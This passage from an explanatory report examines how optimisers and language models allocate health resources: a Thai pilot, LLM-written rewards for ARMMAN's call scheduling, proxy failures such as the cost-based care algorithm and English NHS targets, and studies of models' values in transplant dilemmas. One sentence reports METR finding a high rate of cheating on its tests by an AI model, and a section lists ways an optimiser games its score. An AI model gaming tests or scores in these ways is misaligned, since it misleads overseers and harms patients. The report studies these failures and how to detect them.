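| Composite health score | +23.1 points | +2.4 points | +20.7 points |
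| Nutrition indicators | +19.4% | +3.1% | +16.3 |
| Mental health screening | +31.8% | +5.2% | +26.6 |
| Reduction in behavioural risks | +16.2% | +2.8% | +13.4 |
| Accident rate | −12.7% | −3.4% | −9.3 |

Songserm and colleagues give the pilot's effect as 23.1 points, which is Yasothon's change over the year. Subtracting Roi Et's change gives a controlled estimate of 20.7 points. The composite score also includes screening rates and use of services, so it partly measures what clinics did rather than how healthy people became.

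The pilot compared one province that used the system with one that didn't, so it can't separate the system's effect from anything else that happened in only one of them. A new governor or an energetic health office in Yasothon could produce the same pattern. The very small p-values don't solve this, because they were calculated as if each district were a separate test of the policy, when every district in a province had the same policy.

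Roi Et is also a doubtful comparison. The team says the two provinces have identical regional governance, but Roi Et isn't among the five provinces it lists for Health Region 10. The alcohol crackdown had also taken place in Yasothon shortly before the pilot. Both accidents and drinking count towards the composite score, so some of the improvement may already have been under way.

The pilot averted an estimated 42.8 DALYs per million baht, close to the simulator's prediction of 45.3, but this match is weaker evidence than it appears. Nobody can observe an averted DALY, so the pilot's figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. It also covers one year, while the prediction covers five. The team used its simulator again to explain the gap, which it attributed to late starts, staff training, lower uptake and poor rural connections. The data used to test the finished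 system run to the end of 2023, so an earlier version must have made Yasothon's first plans.

The reported 91% approval comes from interviews with 34 people who ran the programmes. It suggests that officials can work with such a system, but it does not show what Yasothon's residents thought of it. A trial in randomly chosen districts across several provinces, as Songserm and colleagues propose, would give much better evidence of the system's effect.

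### Testing the formulas

The equality goal uses the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises as the amounts become more unequal. For n groups with gains g and an average gain of ḡ:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ| ÷ (2n²ḡ)

The system applies it to the health that each income fifth gains and tries to make it as low as possible. If the gains from poorest to richest are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 years, the differences between all pairs add up to 40, and the Gini is 40 ÷ (2 × 25 × 2) = 0.4. Suppose the five groups start with 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68 healthy years:

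| Gains, poorest to richest | Gini of the gains | Gap between richest and poorest afterwards | Gini of healthy years afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 4 years | 0.012 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 8 years | 0.024 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.4 | 12 years | 0.036 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 8 years | 0.025 |

The formula rates equal gains, which leave the gap unchanged, above gains that halve it. It also gives the same score to a plan that favours the poor and one that favours the rich by the same amount. The score doesn't depend on how large the gains are, so a gain of one year each rates the same as a gain of two.

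The recommended plan's Gini of 0.187 therefore can't show who benefited. If gains changed by equal steps from one income fifth to the next, 0.187 would mean that the richest fifth gained about 2.8 times as much as the poorest, or the reverse. Measuring inequality in people's health after the programme, with the Gini or the Atkinson index, would avoid this problem.

The pilot's figures don't appear to come from the stated formula. The poorest fifth improved by 21.3% and the richest by 24.7%. If the other three fifths were somewhere in between, the Gini of the gains would be at most 0.04, but the reported figure is 0.203. Either the middle fifths had results very different from these, or the team calculated something else, perhaps inequality between individuals. Readers can't compare the pilot's 0.203 with the simulator's 0.187 without knowing which.

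The cost goal divides DALYs averted by money spent, which can favour small, cheap programmes. A programme that averts 10 DALYs for 100,000 baht scores 100 per million baht, while one that averts 40,000 DALYs for a billion baht scores 40. An optimiser that maximised only this ratio would fund the small programme and leave the rest of the budget unspent. If the plan must spend the whole budget, the ratio is redundant, because it ranks plans exactly as total DALYs averted do.

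The formula for total DALYs multiplies each group's averted DALYs by a population weight. This is correct if the DALYs are per person. If they are already totals, the formula counts group size twice, so 100 DALYs averted in a large group score more than 100 averted in a small one.

The settings also give each goal an equal weight of one third, on the grounds that this makes the search "unbiased". In the worked example, the three scores are 2,847 DALYs, 23.9 DALYs per million baht and −0.23 for equality. If the software added these scores without rescaling them, achieving perfect equality would count for less than a quarter of one DALY. Equal weights are meaningful only after the software has put the goals on comparable scales, and the choice of scales then determines how much each goal counts.

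Finally, the description of the equality goal doesn't match its formula. Songserm and colleagues write at the start that the goal takes account of children, working-age adults and older people, but the formula contains only income groups. They later acknowledge that the system doesn't prioritise by age.

### Choosing whom to call when people keep changing

Choosing which mothers in India should get ARMMAN's phone calls is a different kind of problem, because the planner decides about the same mothers every week and their situations change in between. Mathematicians call this a *restless bandit* problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The planner is like a gambler who can play only a few of many machines at a time. The bandits are restless because their states change even when nobody plays them, just as a mother may stop listening, or start again, without a call.

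SAHELI, ARMMAN's system, gives each mother a priority score called a *Whittle index*. Suppose the planner received a reward each time it left a mother alone. Her index is the reward that would make leaving her alone as good as calling her. If she would benefit a lot from a call, the reward has to be large to make up for not calling, so her index is high.

Two hypothetical mothers, Asha and Meena, have both stopped listening. Each has a 20% chance of listening next week without a call. A call raises Asha's chance to 60% and Meena's to 70%, so Meena seems the better choice. But once Asha is listening, she has a 90% chance of continuing each week, and Meena only 40%. If a call has little effect on mothers who are already listening, the index is roughly:

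(chance with a call − chance without) ÷ (1 − (chance of continuing − chance of starting unaided))

For Asha, this is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 1.33 extra weeks of listening. For Meena, it is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.63, so Asha gets the call.

The method makes a very large problem manageable because the software calculates each mother's index separately instead of comparing every possible list of calls. But the quality of the index depends on the *reward*, the number the system receives for each state a person is in. ARMMAN's original reward was 1 or 0 for each week's listening. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, interviewed the charity's staff and learned that this reward gave similar priority to mothers with very different risks of complications in pregnancy. The staff thought listening mattered less for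 low-risk mothers, who often had other sources of help.

Jain and colleagues asked the staff for instructions about groups, such as moving calls from low-risk mothers to high-risk ones, rather than for a better reward. Their software rewrote the past record of calls to follow the instruction, choosing mothers at random within each group, and then worked out which rewards would have made the rewritten record most likely. This spares experts from ranking thousands of mothers by hand. But each mother can end up with her own inferred reward, which is much harder for an outsider to examine than a rule such as "high-risk mothers count double".

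### Rewards written from officials' words

In 2024, researchers also began using language models to write the reward. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave Google's Gemini Pro a priority in plain English and a list of the facts recorded about each mother. The model wrote candidate rewards as code. A simulator showed which age, income and education groups would listen more under each one, and the model used these results to choose a candidate and improve it.

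The team tested 16 priorities in a simulation built from the records of 7,668 mothers. They scaled the results so that calling mothers at random scored 0 and using a reward written by a person for the same priority scored 1. The model's rewards averaged 0.93, while the old reward, which treated all mothers equally, averaged 0.57. The team did not use these rewards to decide which real mothers to call.

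An average of 0.93 can hide large differences between the human and model versions of the same priority. For a priority on older mothers, the human version made a week of listening by a mother in the oldest group count 21 times as much as a week by anyone else, while the model's final version made it count 1.2 times as much. Both prioritise older mothers, and the instruction didn't specify by how much. For a priority on "technically challenged" mothers, the human version favoured those who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. The model's first version included mothers who couldn't read and those who preferred evening calls. Its final version favoured those who used a husband's phone and had also joined through certain organisations.

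In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found that this method struggled when officials named two priorities at once. It sometimes chose a reward that was worse for both prioritised groups than another candidate it had already generated. Favouring mothers with low incomes also reduced listening among highly educated mothers, whom the instruction hadn't mentioned.

In their solution, the language model writes 20 candidates but no longer makes the final choice. The software scores every candidate on each priority and picks the winner using a rule the user chooses. The rule can select the candidate with the largest total score, the largest product of the scores, or the best result for the priority that does worst. The user can also add a goal of leaving other groups as they were.

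Scoring side effects worked much better than adding an instruction to avoid them. When the team added only the instruction to the earlier method, its measure of unintended shifts barely moved, from 0.302 to 0.276, and the benefit to the priority groups disappeared. When the new method scored side effects, the measure fell from 0.316 to 0.099, and the priority groups still gained. This is good evidence for keeping trade-offs in a visible formula. But the team used real records only for how mothers behaved without calls and invented the effects of calls, so the sizes of these results may not carry over to a real programme.

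Work since then has concentrated on privacy and speed, because a charity may not want to send mothers' records to an outside company, and repeated simulations are slow for large populations. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, trained a small open model, Phi-3 Mini, to write the reward in one attempt. They evaluated the result using human-written rewards. The best version scored 5,905, compared with 6,073 for the 2024 method running on a newer Gemini model.

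Another language model, rather than a health official, chose the examples the small model learned from. It judged 9,500 pairs of rewards and picked the one in each pair that seemed to fit the instruction better. Its judgements were unreliable enough that most versions improved on the human-written measure after the team deliberately corrupted some of the judgements.

One of the published examples shows why somebody needs to read the code. The instruction was to prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries. The more cautious version of the small model wrote:

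listening + 3 × (youngest two or oldest age groups) + 2 × (lowest two education groups)

Nobody had asked for a priority on education. As printed, the formula also adds both bonuses whether or not the mother listens. A call can't change a bonus she gets anyway, so the formula would leave every mother's Whittle index unchanged and give the young and elderly no priority. The printed version may be shorthand for the real code, but an official who read only the instruction would have no way of knowing.

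All these experiments used older models, and current ones write code more reliably. Better coding would probably prevent the misplaced bonus, but it wouldn't settle whether "prioritise older mothers" means 1.2 times or 21 times, because the person who wrote the instruction may not have decided. A language model could help most by asking, or by showing the official who would gain and lose calls under several weights.

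### What the specification must contain

A written specification needs enough detail for two programmers who have never met to build systems that rank the same plans in the same order. For the region's 10 million dollars, it might include these entries alongside the earlier choices about QALYs, discounting and whose health counts:

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The yearly split between child nutrition, mental health and road safety. The system proposes and the council decides. |
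| Main goal | The total number of QALYs residents gain, with the formula, the units and the period it covers. |
| Weights | A QALY for the poorest fifth counts as 1.5. The same weight applies when that group loses health. |
| Limits | Every district keeps a clinic, no programme loses more than 20% of its money in a year, and no treatment is compulsory. |
| Conflicts between limits | The 20% rule gives way first. If no plan meets the others, the system proposes nothing and reports why. |
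| Unspent money | The plan allocates the whole budget unless the council agrees to hold some back. |
| Options | The council sees five plans, including the one with the most QALYs and the one that does most for the poorest fifth, with the costs and losses of each. |
| Evidence | The version of the simulator, the years of data behind it, and the source of each programme's estimated effect. |
| Words and code | The specification prints the formula beside a plain description. If they disagree, the operator stops and asks the council. |
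| Test cases | Small invented examples, with the order in which the system must rank them. |

The test cases take little effort to write and are probably the most neglected part of the specification. The council could require that gains of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 years, from the poorest fifth to the richest, rank above 2 years for every fifth, and that equal gains rank above the reverse pattern. With a weight of 1.5 on the poorest fifth, the three patterns score 12, 11 and 10, so this specification passes. The Thai equality formula would fail within a minute, before anyone had built a simulator. Council members don't need to follow the mathematics to write such cases, since they only have to say which of two outcomes they prefer.

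## When the score improves and health does not

A specification can pass every test case and still fail patients, because the number an optimiser raises is usually a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people want. Medical spending can stand in for illness, recorded waiting time can stand in for prompt care, and a simulator's estimate can stand in for QALYs that nobody has gained yet.

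### Why pressure weakens a proxy

Every proxy contains some error, and picking the highest score favours options whose errors raise their scores. Imagine 1,000 possible plans for the region's budget. Their true health gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 QALYs, and the errors in their estimates follow another with the same standard deviation. If a committee looks at five plans and picks the one with the best score, that score will on average be about 16 QALYs above the mean, of which 8 are real. If an optimiser searches all 1,000, the best score will on average be about 46 above the mean, of which 23 are real. The wider search produces a larger health gain, but it also overstates that gain by 23 QALYs instead of 8.

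Rare, large errors do more damage. If a typing mistake adds 100 QALYs to one plan's score, the committee has a 1 in 200 chance of seeing that plan, but the optimiser will almost certainly choose it, although it may be no better than average.

A proxy can also weaken because people change their behaviour once something depends on the proxy. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British attempts to control inflation through money supply targets. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote him as saying that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed on it for control purposes".

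### A care programme that predicted costs

Suppose two patients with the same illness each need ten clinic visits a year, at $200 a visit. One lives nearby and makes all ten, but the other has no car and makes only six. A system trained to predict spending will correctly estimate $2,000 for the first patient and $1,200 for the second.

Suppose the system has one place on a programme that helps a patient attend two more visits a year. It gives the place to the patient with the higher predicted cost, so the gap between the two patients grows from four visits to six. Giving it to the second patient would have cut the gap to two. Next year's records show costs of $2,400 and $1,200, and a system retrained on those records ranks the second patient even further behind. An auditor who checked the cost predictions would find nothing wrong with them.

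*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing help and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The team had access that outsiders rarely get to the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the quantity its developers had trained it to predict.

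Researchers tested the score on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

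Without using race, the algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, and its predictions were accurate for both groups. Black patients cost only about 3–4% more than White patients with the same score. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because spending differed between equally ill Black and White patients, a score that predicted spending accurately for both groups could not also measure illness accurately.

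Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. In a simulation, the team replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5%. The difference measures the size of the problem, but a better algorithm might not reach 46.5%, because the swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no real system could know in advance.

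To see what a real system might achieve, the team trained three new models that differed only in their *label*, the quantity a model learns to predict:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% of scores | That group's share of all costs | That group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
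| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Relabelling therefore nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

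These results describe who would get help, but the study didn't test whether the programme made those patients healthier. The number of active conditions is a much better proxy than cost for how much a patient would benefit, but it is still a proxy, and it leaves out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for most patients, and they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness within the same score bands would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

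One reason may be that doctors see patients one at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes this point about a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the alarm before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

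Later work has looked for ways to catch a bad label earlier. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validity tests would have approved cost as a label, since it reliably measures how much care people use. That is true of tests that check only against use, but Obermeyer and colleagues caught the problem with an ordinary calibration test against illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that uses a small sample to choose the least biased label, and tries it on 1,024 patients with the same choice between cost and need. The method can compare only labels that somebody has already collected.

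Averages can hide errors even when the auditor checks against illness. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used a public synthetic version of the 2019 data and converted the cost-based score into a prediction of illness. They used one part of the data to group patients by the features that best predict illness, and another part to measure the errors in each group. They detected no error overall, but the predictions underestimated illness in the sickest groups, which made up a third of the records, and overestimated it in the rest.

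Black patients were overrepresented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. These two problems need different remedies, because correcting the score for all very sick patients would help with the first but could leave the second in place.

### Targets in the English health service

People respond to proxies too, especially when their jobs depend on them. From 2001, the government gave English health service organisations a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of organisations that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal.

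Waiting times fell. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments dropped from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited over a year for planned hospital treatment, according to official figures. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares who had waited that long were 10%, 16% and 22%. The writer Nicholas Timmins says there is "no doubt" that the approach worked and that waits fell "sharply and steadily", in a quotation that the London School of Economics, where Bevan worked, uses to present his research.

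Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and few calls just after it. Auditors also found that nine health service organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, though junior staff made some of these adjustments by following incorrect procedures.

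Patient surveys help separate real gains from false ones. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05, while the official figure reached 96%. Care probably got faster, but by less than the official figures showed.

Other gains harmed patients whom the targets did not cover. Some hospitals cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances to answer new calls. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher.

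Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. This is compatible with Timmins's view, because he is describing waiting times, while they also ask what happened to the rest of the health service.

### How an optimiser can raise its score

An allocation system can do the same things without a motive such as fear of losing a job, because a thorough search will tend to find a plan that scores well even if it does so for a bad reason. More capable AI hasn't removed the problem. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, detected a higher rate of cheating on its tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026).

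A system could *choose easier patients*. Suppose it has 100 places for talking therapy and its score is the number of patients who recover. Among people with mild depression, 80% recover with therapy and 70% without it. Among people with severe depression, 50% recover with therapy and 20% without it. If the system gives every place to people with mild depression, it scores 80 and produces 10 extra recoveries. If it gives every place to people with severe depression, it scores only 50 but produces 30 extra recoveries. Publishing surgeons' death rates may create a similar temptation. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that some surgeons avoid high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from an operation.

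It could also *move harm beyond the measurement period*. Moving nurses from diabetes check-ups to urgent care might gain 100 QALYs this year but lose 20 a year for ten years, starting in year three. The plan would score +100 over two years but −100, before discounting, over its full course. The English eye clinic shows how this can happen without anyone intending harm, since a missed follow-up looks like an open appointment slot on the day.

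*Neglecting unmeasured conditions* is harder to prevent. An optimiser will take staff from a chronic pain clinic if pain isn't in its objective, and each transfer will look like an improvement. Adding more measures helps only if they are good. Bevan and Hood cite Holmström and Milgrom's classic economic model, in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones can prevent serious distortion when important parts of the work go unmeasured. They also cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care.

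An optimiser trained in a simulator can *exploit the simulator's errors*. If the code counts a prevented illness twice when two programmes reach the same child, the best-scoring plan may send both programmes to the same children and neither to the next village. The Thai system's plans that were rejected may be a milder example, since they assumed an unrealistic 85% take-up. Testing a plan in the same simulator used to produce it can't reveal this kind of error.

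Finally, a system can *learn from data gathered only where services already exist*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that medical records reflect underdiagnosis and barriers to care as well as illness. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people with depression, but the one with a clinic has diagnosed 600 of them and the other only 100. A system that divides 700 treatment places by recorded need will give 600 to the first district. The new staff there will diagnose more people, and next year's split will be more unequal.

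*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding a variable to a model can improve its predictions of a proxy while worsening its predictions of the real outcome. This can happen when, among otherwise similar cases, the variable correlates with the proxy and the real outcome in opposite directions.

Distance to a clinic could easily be such a fact. If two villages have the same number of recorded cases, the more remote one probably has more illness, because fewer of its sick people reach a doctor. But it will probably also record fewer cases next year. A model that learns to predict recorded cases will therefore use distance to send the remote village less money, when it ought to get more.

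Each of these failures leaves signs that officials can look for:

| Failure | Sign that it is happening | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing | Patients with the same score are much sicker in one group than in another | Compare scores with diagnoses, test results and survival, both by group and among similar patients |
| Staff alter the records | Results bunch just inside a cut-off | Compare the records with original call logs and with what patients report |
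| The system chooses easier patients | Recovery rates rise while the patients it selects become less ill | Give some places by lottery and compare the winners with those who missed out |
| Harm falls after the measurement period | Overdue check-ups accumulate, or results worsen soon after the period ends | Follow the same patients for several more years and score the plan again |
| Unmeasured conditions lose out | Staff and money leave services that the objective omits | Inspect some of those services at random and survey their patients |
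| The plan exploits simulator errors | The best plan is unlike anything tried before, or its gains shrink in a pilot | Score it in a simulator that another team built from different data, then try it in randomly chosen districts |
| The data cover only existing services | Recorded illness is highest near clinics and jumps when a new one opens | Survey randomly chosen households, including people who have never seen a doctor |

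Checking with a household survey takes months, and checking with a lottery means losing some health benefit if the system was choosing patients well. A region could limit that loss by assigning only 5% of places by lottery, but it would then need longer to collect enough results.

The checks can also become targets. Bevan and Hood recommend some randomness in monitoring, so that managers know the rules but not exactly what inspectors will look at or when. For software, the equivalent is to keep the results of a check out of the training data. That may not be enough if officials keep adjusting the system until it passes. If they reject 20 versions based on one household survey, the 21st may pass only because it happens to suit the households in that sample. They would need to survey new households before trusting it.

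## The values language models bring with them

Unlike an optimiser, a language model can propose an allocation without a written objective. If an official asks it to divide 10 million dollars "fairly" between child nutrition, mental health and road safety, it will propose a split without being told what "fairly" means. Its priorities come from its training, and the official and the developer may both be unaware of them. This matters whenever a ministry uses a language model to compare plans, advise a committee or turn a policy into code. Researchers have begun to measure these priorities, mostly by giving models short invented cases about patients.

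### Two patients and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, first released in June 2025, compared nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with people who had answered the same questions in earlier studies. In one experiment, 289 people and each model, run 30 times, chose between eight types of patient. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had no other major illness or had skin cancer in remission.

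The models agreed with people about which two types of patient should come first and which two last, but often disagreed about what mattered most. People generally put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models' choices depended on a single feature. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People made exceptions, such as preferring an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

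The researchers also used cases that had divided people in earlier work. In several, most models chose the patient most people had turned down. The models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and to working hours after the transplant, and less to time already spent waiting. A system built on such a model could move long-waiting patients down the list without anyone having decided that waiting should count for less.

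The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 questions, 17% of people's answers differed from the most common one, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers over 60 runs. When flipping a coin was added as an option, people used it in nearly every case and models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as a request for more information, made little difference overall.

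A study from August 2026, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found almost the opposite. It tested 12 models in 19 configurations, some with extended reasoning, and ran each version of each case ten times. The cases involved giving a kidney to one of two patients. One had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs, and had since stopped. The other had no such history. In an earlier study with the same cases, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient with no such history and 3.2% gave it to the other. Most models chose to allocate the kidney at random. Models with extended reasoning picked the patient with no such history only 9.4% of the time, and the others did so 24.7% of the time.

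Models and people gave almost identical ratings of patients' responsibility for their own behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But models rated allocating the kidney on that basis as more unfair, averaging 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. When models had rated a patient as highly responsible and still chose at random, their written reasoning usually acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

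The two studies probably got different results on coin flips because their cases were different. The patients in the first differed in age, drinking and dependants, while those in the second were identical apart from a past habit that didn't affect how well the transplant would work. The researchers tried the words "flip a coin" in the second study too, and models still chose at random. Most of the models in the second study were also newer, which may have contributed. An agency therefore shouldn't conclude from one set of cases that a model is decisive or cautious in general.

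### One set of values for every patient

*What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, May 2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models and 20 physicians. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. In 21 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Each model answered every case ten times. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent in the cases that divided physicians most.

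To infer the values behind these choices, the team labelled each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or not affecting (0) each of four principles: autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. They then estimated each principle's weight with a formula that has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney surveys but uses these labels in place of patients' features.

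Suppose holding the psychiatric patient promotes benefit and avoids harm but violates autonomy and justice, and discharging the patient does the reverse. The labels for the two options then differ by 2 on every principle. With invented weights of 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for each of the other principles, the log-odds of choosing to hold the patient are 2 × (0.1 + 0.1) − 2 × (0.5 + 0.1) = −0.8, a probability of 31%.

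The team estimated that the physicians as a group put 44.4% of their total weight on autonomy. Nine of the 12 models had priorities within the normal range for individual physicians. The other three, GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, put between 6.1% and 12.8% on autonomy. These estimates are rough because 20 physicians can't represent the profession, the dilemmas mostly reflect American bioethics, and the method couldn't distinguish the weights of half the physicians from equal weights.

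As a group, the models were about as varied as the physicians, but a health system will often buy only one model. Suppose a dilemma comes up 1,000 times a year and physicians split 55 to 45 over it. About 450 patients would get the less popular option if physicians decided, but perhaps none would if one model made every decision.

Because of this consistency, patients with the same condition get the same answer at every clinic, and officials can correct a bad priority in one place. But the same kind of patient also loses every time, and can't get a different answer by seeking a second opinion from another clinic that uses the same model.

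Chandak and colleagues suggest a jury of several models. A majority vote wouldn't restore the variety, because if nine of 12 models always favour one option, the jury will always choose it. But a split jury could show officials which cases are contested, so that people could decide those.

### Equal shares or the largest total

Two other studies seem to disagree about what models count as fair. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, August 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases about patients with rare diseases. Each model had to choose between two options by replying with a single letter. The models chose the option representing justice in 57–70% of the cases that offered one, a higher rate than for any other principle. Most of those choices fell into a category the team called equality. The study did not compare the models' choices with people's.

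In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked three models from 2024 to divide objects fairly between people, given how much each person valued each object. Suppose Ann values each of three objects at 10 points and Ben values each at 6. Giving all three to Ann produces the largest total value, 30 points. Giving one to Ben reduces the total to 26 but makes the division *envy-free up to one item*, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's bundle if one item were removed from it.

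| Method | Total value, as a share of the maximum | Average score for envy-freeness up to one item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| A standard fair-division algorithm | 86% | 100% |

The models came close to the largest possible total but often left somebody with very little. The algorithm guaranteed a fair division by this standard, but its total was slightly lower. The models did better on real cases from a website that helps people divide goods.

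Both studies tested GPT-4o, so differences between models can't fully explain why one study found a preference for equality and the other a preference for total welfare. The tasks differed more. The rare-disease cases typically set justice against one patient's benefit or wishes, rather than equal shares against the largest total.

"Equality" also had an unusual meaning. Zhao and colleagues define it partly as considering whether a therapy costing, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of the budget. A health economist would call this opportunity cost. If the therapy would give one child 20 QALYs and the same money would produce 100 QALYs elsewhere, refusing the therapy would count as equality in the rare-disease study, but it would also maximize total health.

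The two findings therefore don't directly conflict, and may reflect the same tendency. A clearer test would divide 100 courses of treatment between two equal-sized districts, with each course worth 2 QALYs in the first district and 1 in the second. An equal split would produce 150 QALYs, while sending every course to the first district would produce 200.

The wording of a prompt also affects which objective a model favours. When Cookson and colleagues gave the models a mathematical definition of envy-freeness, without the word "fair" or the story about sharing goods, GPT-4o and Gemini no longer sacrificed envy-freeness for a larger total as they had before, but Claude still favoured the total. This supports giving a model a mathematical definition rather than a word like "fair", although the evidence comes from old models.

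The rare-disease study also found that the models' choices varied with who was making the decision. For three GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. But the study didn't vary the decision-maker within the same case, so some of this effect may come from differences between the cases. About 91% of the justice cases in that analysis involved committees.

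### From answers to budgets

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's answers to short cases predict its decisions when it runs a health budget. There is some reason to expect a connection. Chandak and colleagues reworded the sentences about values in their dilemmas and retested three models. Fewer than 9% of choices changed, compared with 3% when the team repeated the original text and 23% when it reversed the values. The models' choices therefore depended more on content than on phrasing, though most stayed the same even after the reversal.

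Other evidence suggests that a model can judge by one standard and act by another. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) tested 11 models and found that most judged a share fair if it was *proportional*, meaning that each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total value as they see it. But the three models that Cookson and colleagues asked to divide goods averaged only 12–22% on that standard. The experiments and most of the models differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites several studies in which models' choices departed from their stated values, including *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025).

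Running a budget also differs from choosing between two patients. A model that picks at random between patients might split money equally among three programmes, or it might find enough differences between the programmes to rank them. Small preferences can add up to a large shift that no single case would reveal. If a system that adjusts spending monthly moved 1% of the region's budget away from mental health each time, mental health's share would be 12 percentage points lower after a year.

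### Whether models should match people

Developers can bring a model's answers closer to people's by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples. *Who Gets the Kidney?* fine-tuned four small open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on the other ten decisions from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, or from 45% to 66% when people could also choose a coin flip.

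This is a large improvement, but a decision tree, a much simpler program fitted to the same data, scored 78% and 64%. An agency that only wanted to predict such choices could use the tree, which is far easier to inspect. The fine-tuned models also learned to flip coins, but usually not in the same cases as people. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

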